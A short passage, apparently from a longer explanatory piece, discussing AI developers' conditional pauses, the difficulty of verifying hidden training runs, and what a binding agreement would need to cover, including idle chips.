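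Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. Verification would be difficult because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. A binding agreement would turn the pauses of 2026 into a lasting source of delay. It would also have to cover what developers do with chips left idle by a pause, since OpenAI's researchers found other uses for most of theirs within a week.
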